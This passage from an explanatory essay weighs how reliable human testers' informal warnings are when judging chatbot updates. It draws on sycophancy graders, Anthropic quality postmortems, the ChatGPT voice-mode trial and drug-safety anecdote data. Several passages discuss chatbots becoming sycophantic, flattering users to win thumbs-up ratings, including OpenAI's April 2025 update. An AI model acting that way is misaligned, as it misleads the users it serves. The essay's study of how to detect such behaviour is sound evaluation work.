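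Other evidence favors automated graders. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another about sycophancy 75.2 percent of the time, while a grader based on GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 81.5 percent of the time. A majority verdict varies less than one person's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a good grader can be about as reliable as a single person at finding a kind of sycophancy that someone has already defined.

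An episode at Anthropic shows that people can notice a problem nobody has defined. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, but three infrastructure bugs were degrading the answers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the final result would pass such an answer, but a user waiting for it might notice the mistakes along the way.

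In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for about six weeks, and their descriptions of the problem varied widely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the variation to three unrelated changes Anthropic had made, each of which affected different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms the three causes and says that the company has fixed them all.

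These cases support taking vague complaints seriously, but they are weaker evidence that expert testers can notice what averages hide. The people who noticed were users, who far outnumber any company's testers and try a much wider range of tasks. Anthropic's own staff had released all three Claude Code changes.

### What testers revealed about voice mode

Testers can also reveal a problem through their behavior, without reporting one. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, which sighed and paused to take breaths. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these testers thanked the chatbot more often and, when the testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". The new voice prompted OpenAI's researchers to study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT for the first time. They first analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users, then ran the month-long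 trial with MIT.

The testers' goodbyes drew attention to a problem worth studying and suggested that voice was the cause. The trial did not support that explanation, since people in the voice groups were no more dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time.

"I'll miss you" might have been a joke or ordinary politeness, and a few testers can't show how common attachment is. But no A/B metric tracked goodbyes, and without remarks like this one, researchers might not have thought to ask about attachment. Kirk and colleagues later measured something similar systematically by asking participants how sad they felt as conversations ended.

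### How often such warnings are false alarms

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for chatbot testers, but there are comparable data from drug safety. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) followed up the first reports of suspected side effects that four medical journals published in 1963. Of the 47 reports that were anecdotes, often about a single patient, 35 had proved clearly correct eighteen years later.

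The success rate is weaker evidence for trusting anecdotes than it seems, because it depended on the kind of report. Twenty-eight reports had been convincing from the start, but only 7 of the other 19 had been confirmed. The remaining 12 may still have been true, since some side effects are so rare that nobody may have reported another case. The journals' editors had presumably rejected many weaker reports, so a regulator that collected every suspicion would probably find more false alarms.

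The convincing reports had features that a tester's report can have too. In some, the patient had the same reaction after taking the drug again. A tester can repeat a result far more easily, by running the same prompt many times on the old and new models. In other reports, the drug's known effects explained the reaction. For a chatbot, the explanation might be a training change, such as a new reward for thumbs-ups. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers said that a model "felt" slightly off. That warning gave the developer neither a repeatable result nor an explanation, so it was closer to the 19 reports that needed checking.

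Often nobody checks whether a suspected problem is real. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for follow-up research on 56 suspected side effects found by statistical screening. It found no study that confirmed any of them and one that reported no link. Most of the 56 were unresolved. A developer that notes its testers' doubts but releases the model anyway will learn just as little about whether those doubts were justified, unless the model fails conspicuously.

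### The case for discounting testers

Testers often give vague warnings, and most of the oddities they notice are minor. Lambert writes that labs often produce models that seem weird, and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong. His example is Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than the version before it because it hallucinated and behaved strangely. A company that held back every model that felt odd would delay many useful ones. The company can reduce this problem by asking testers for the prompts and replies that bothered them, but some real problems will be hard to put into words at first.

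Testers also differ from most users. Lambert suspects that many people at leading labs miss problems because they use clever prompts or special versions of a model. An experienced model designer is unlikely to talk to a chatbot the way a lonely teenager does late at night.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, show how much a judgment of a model can depend on the user. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who used AI daily, and 86 percent had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They then rewrote coding problems to suit four fictional users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer, and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won only 3 percent of comparisons with a smaller model on the original problems but 77 percent on the personalized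 ones. Rewriting the problems without personalizing them changed little. The experiment supports testing beyond benchmarks but also implies that one tester's preference may not hold for someone with different needs.

A tester can mistake a matter of taste for harm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend, although outside experts considered it safer. A tester who valued warmth might have flagged GPT-5 as too cold. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could have had this bias, since it had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Its objection to the April 2025 update is somewhat more credible because the team was criticizing too much of a quality it generally wanted.

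Hindsight may be the most serious problem, because it affects which cases people talk about. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. People are more likely to remember the times this was true. In the example with 1,000 updates, testers flagged 162 that had good A/B results. If the developer had released them all, the 54 sycophantic ones might have led to complaints and news stories, but nobody would have written about the 108 sound ones.

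A journalist who investigated only the sycophantic updates would find that testers had warned about 60 percent of them, but would not learn how often testers also flagged sound updates. A flag would be good evidence of sycophancy if testers wrongly flagged 15 percent of sound updates, but nearly worthless if they flagged half. To measure that rate, a developer would have to record its testers' verdicts before they learned the A/B result, then check the updates nobody complained about as carefully as the ones that failed.
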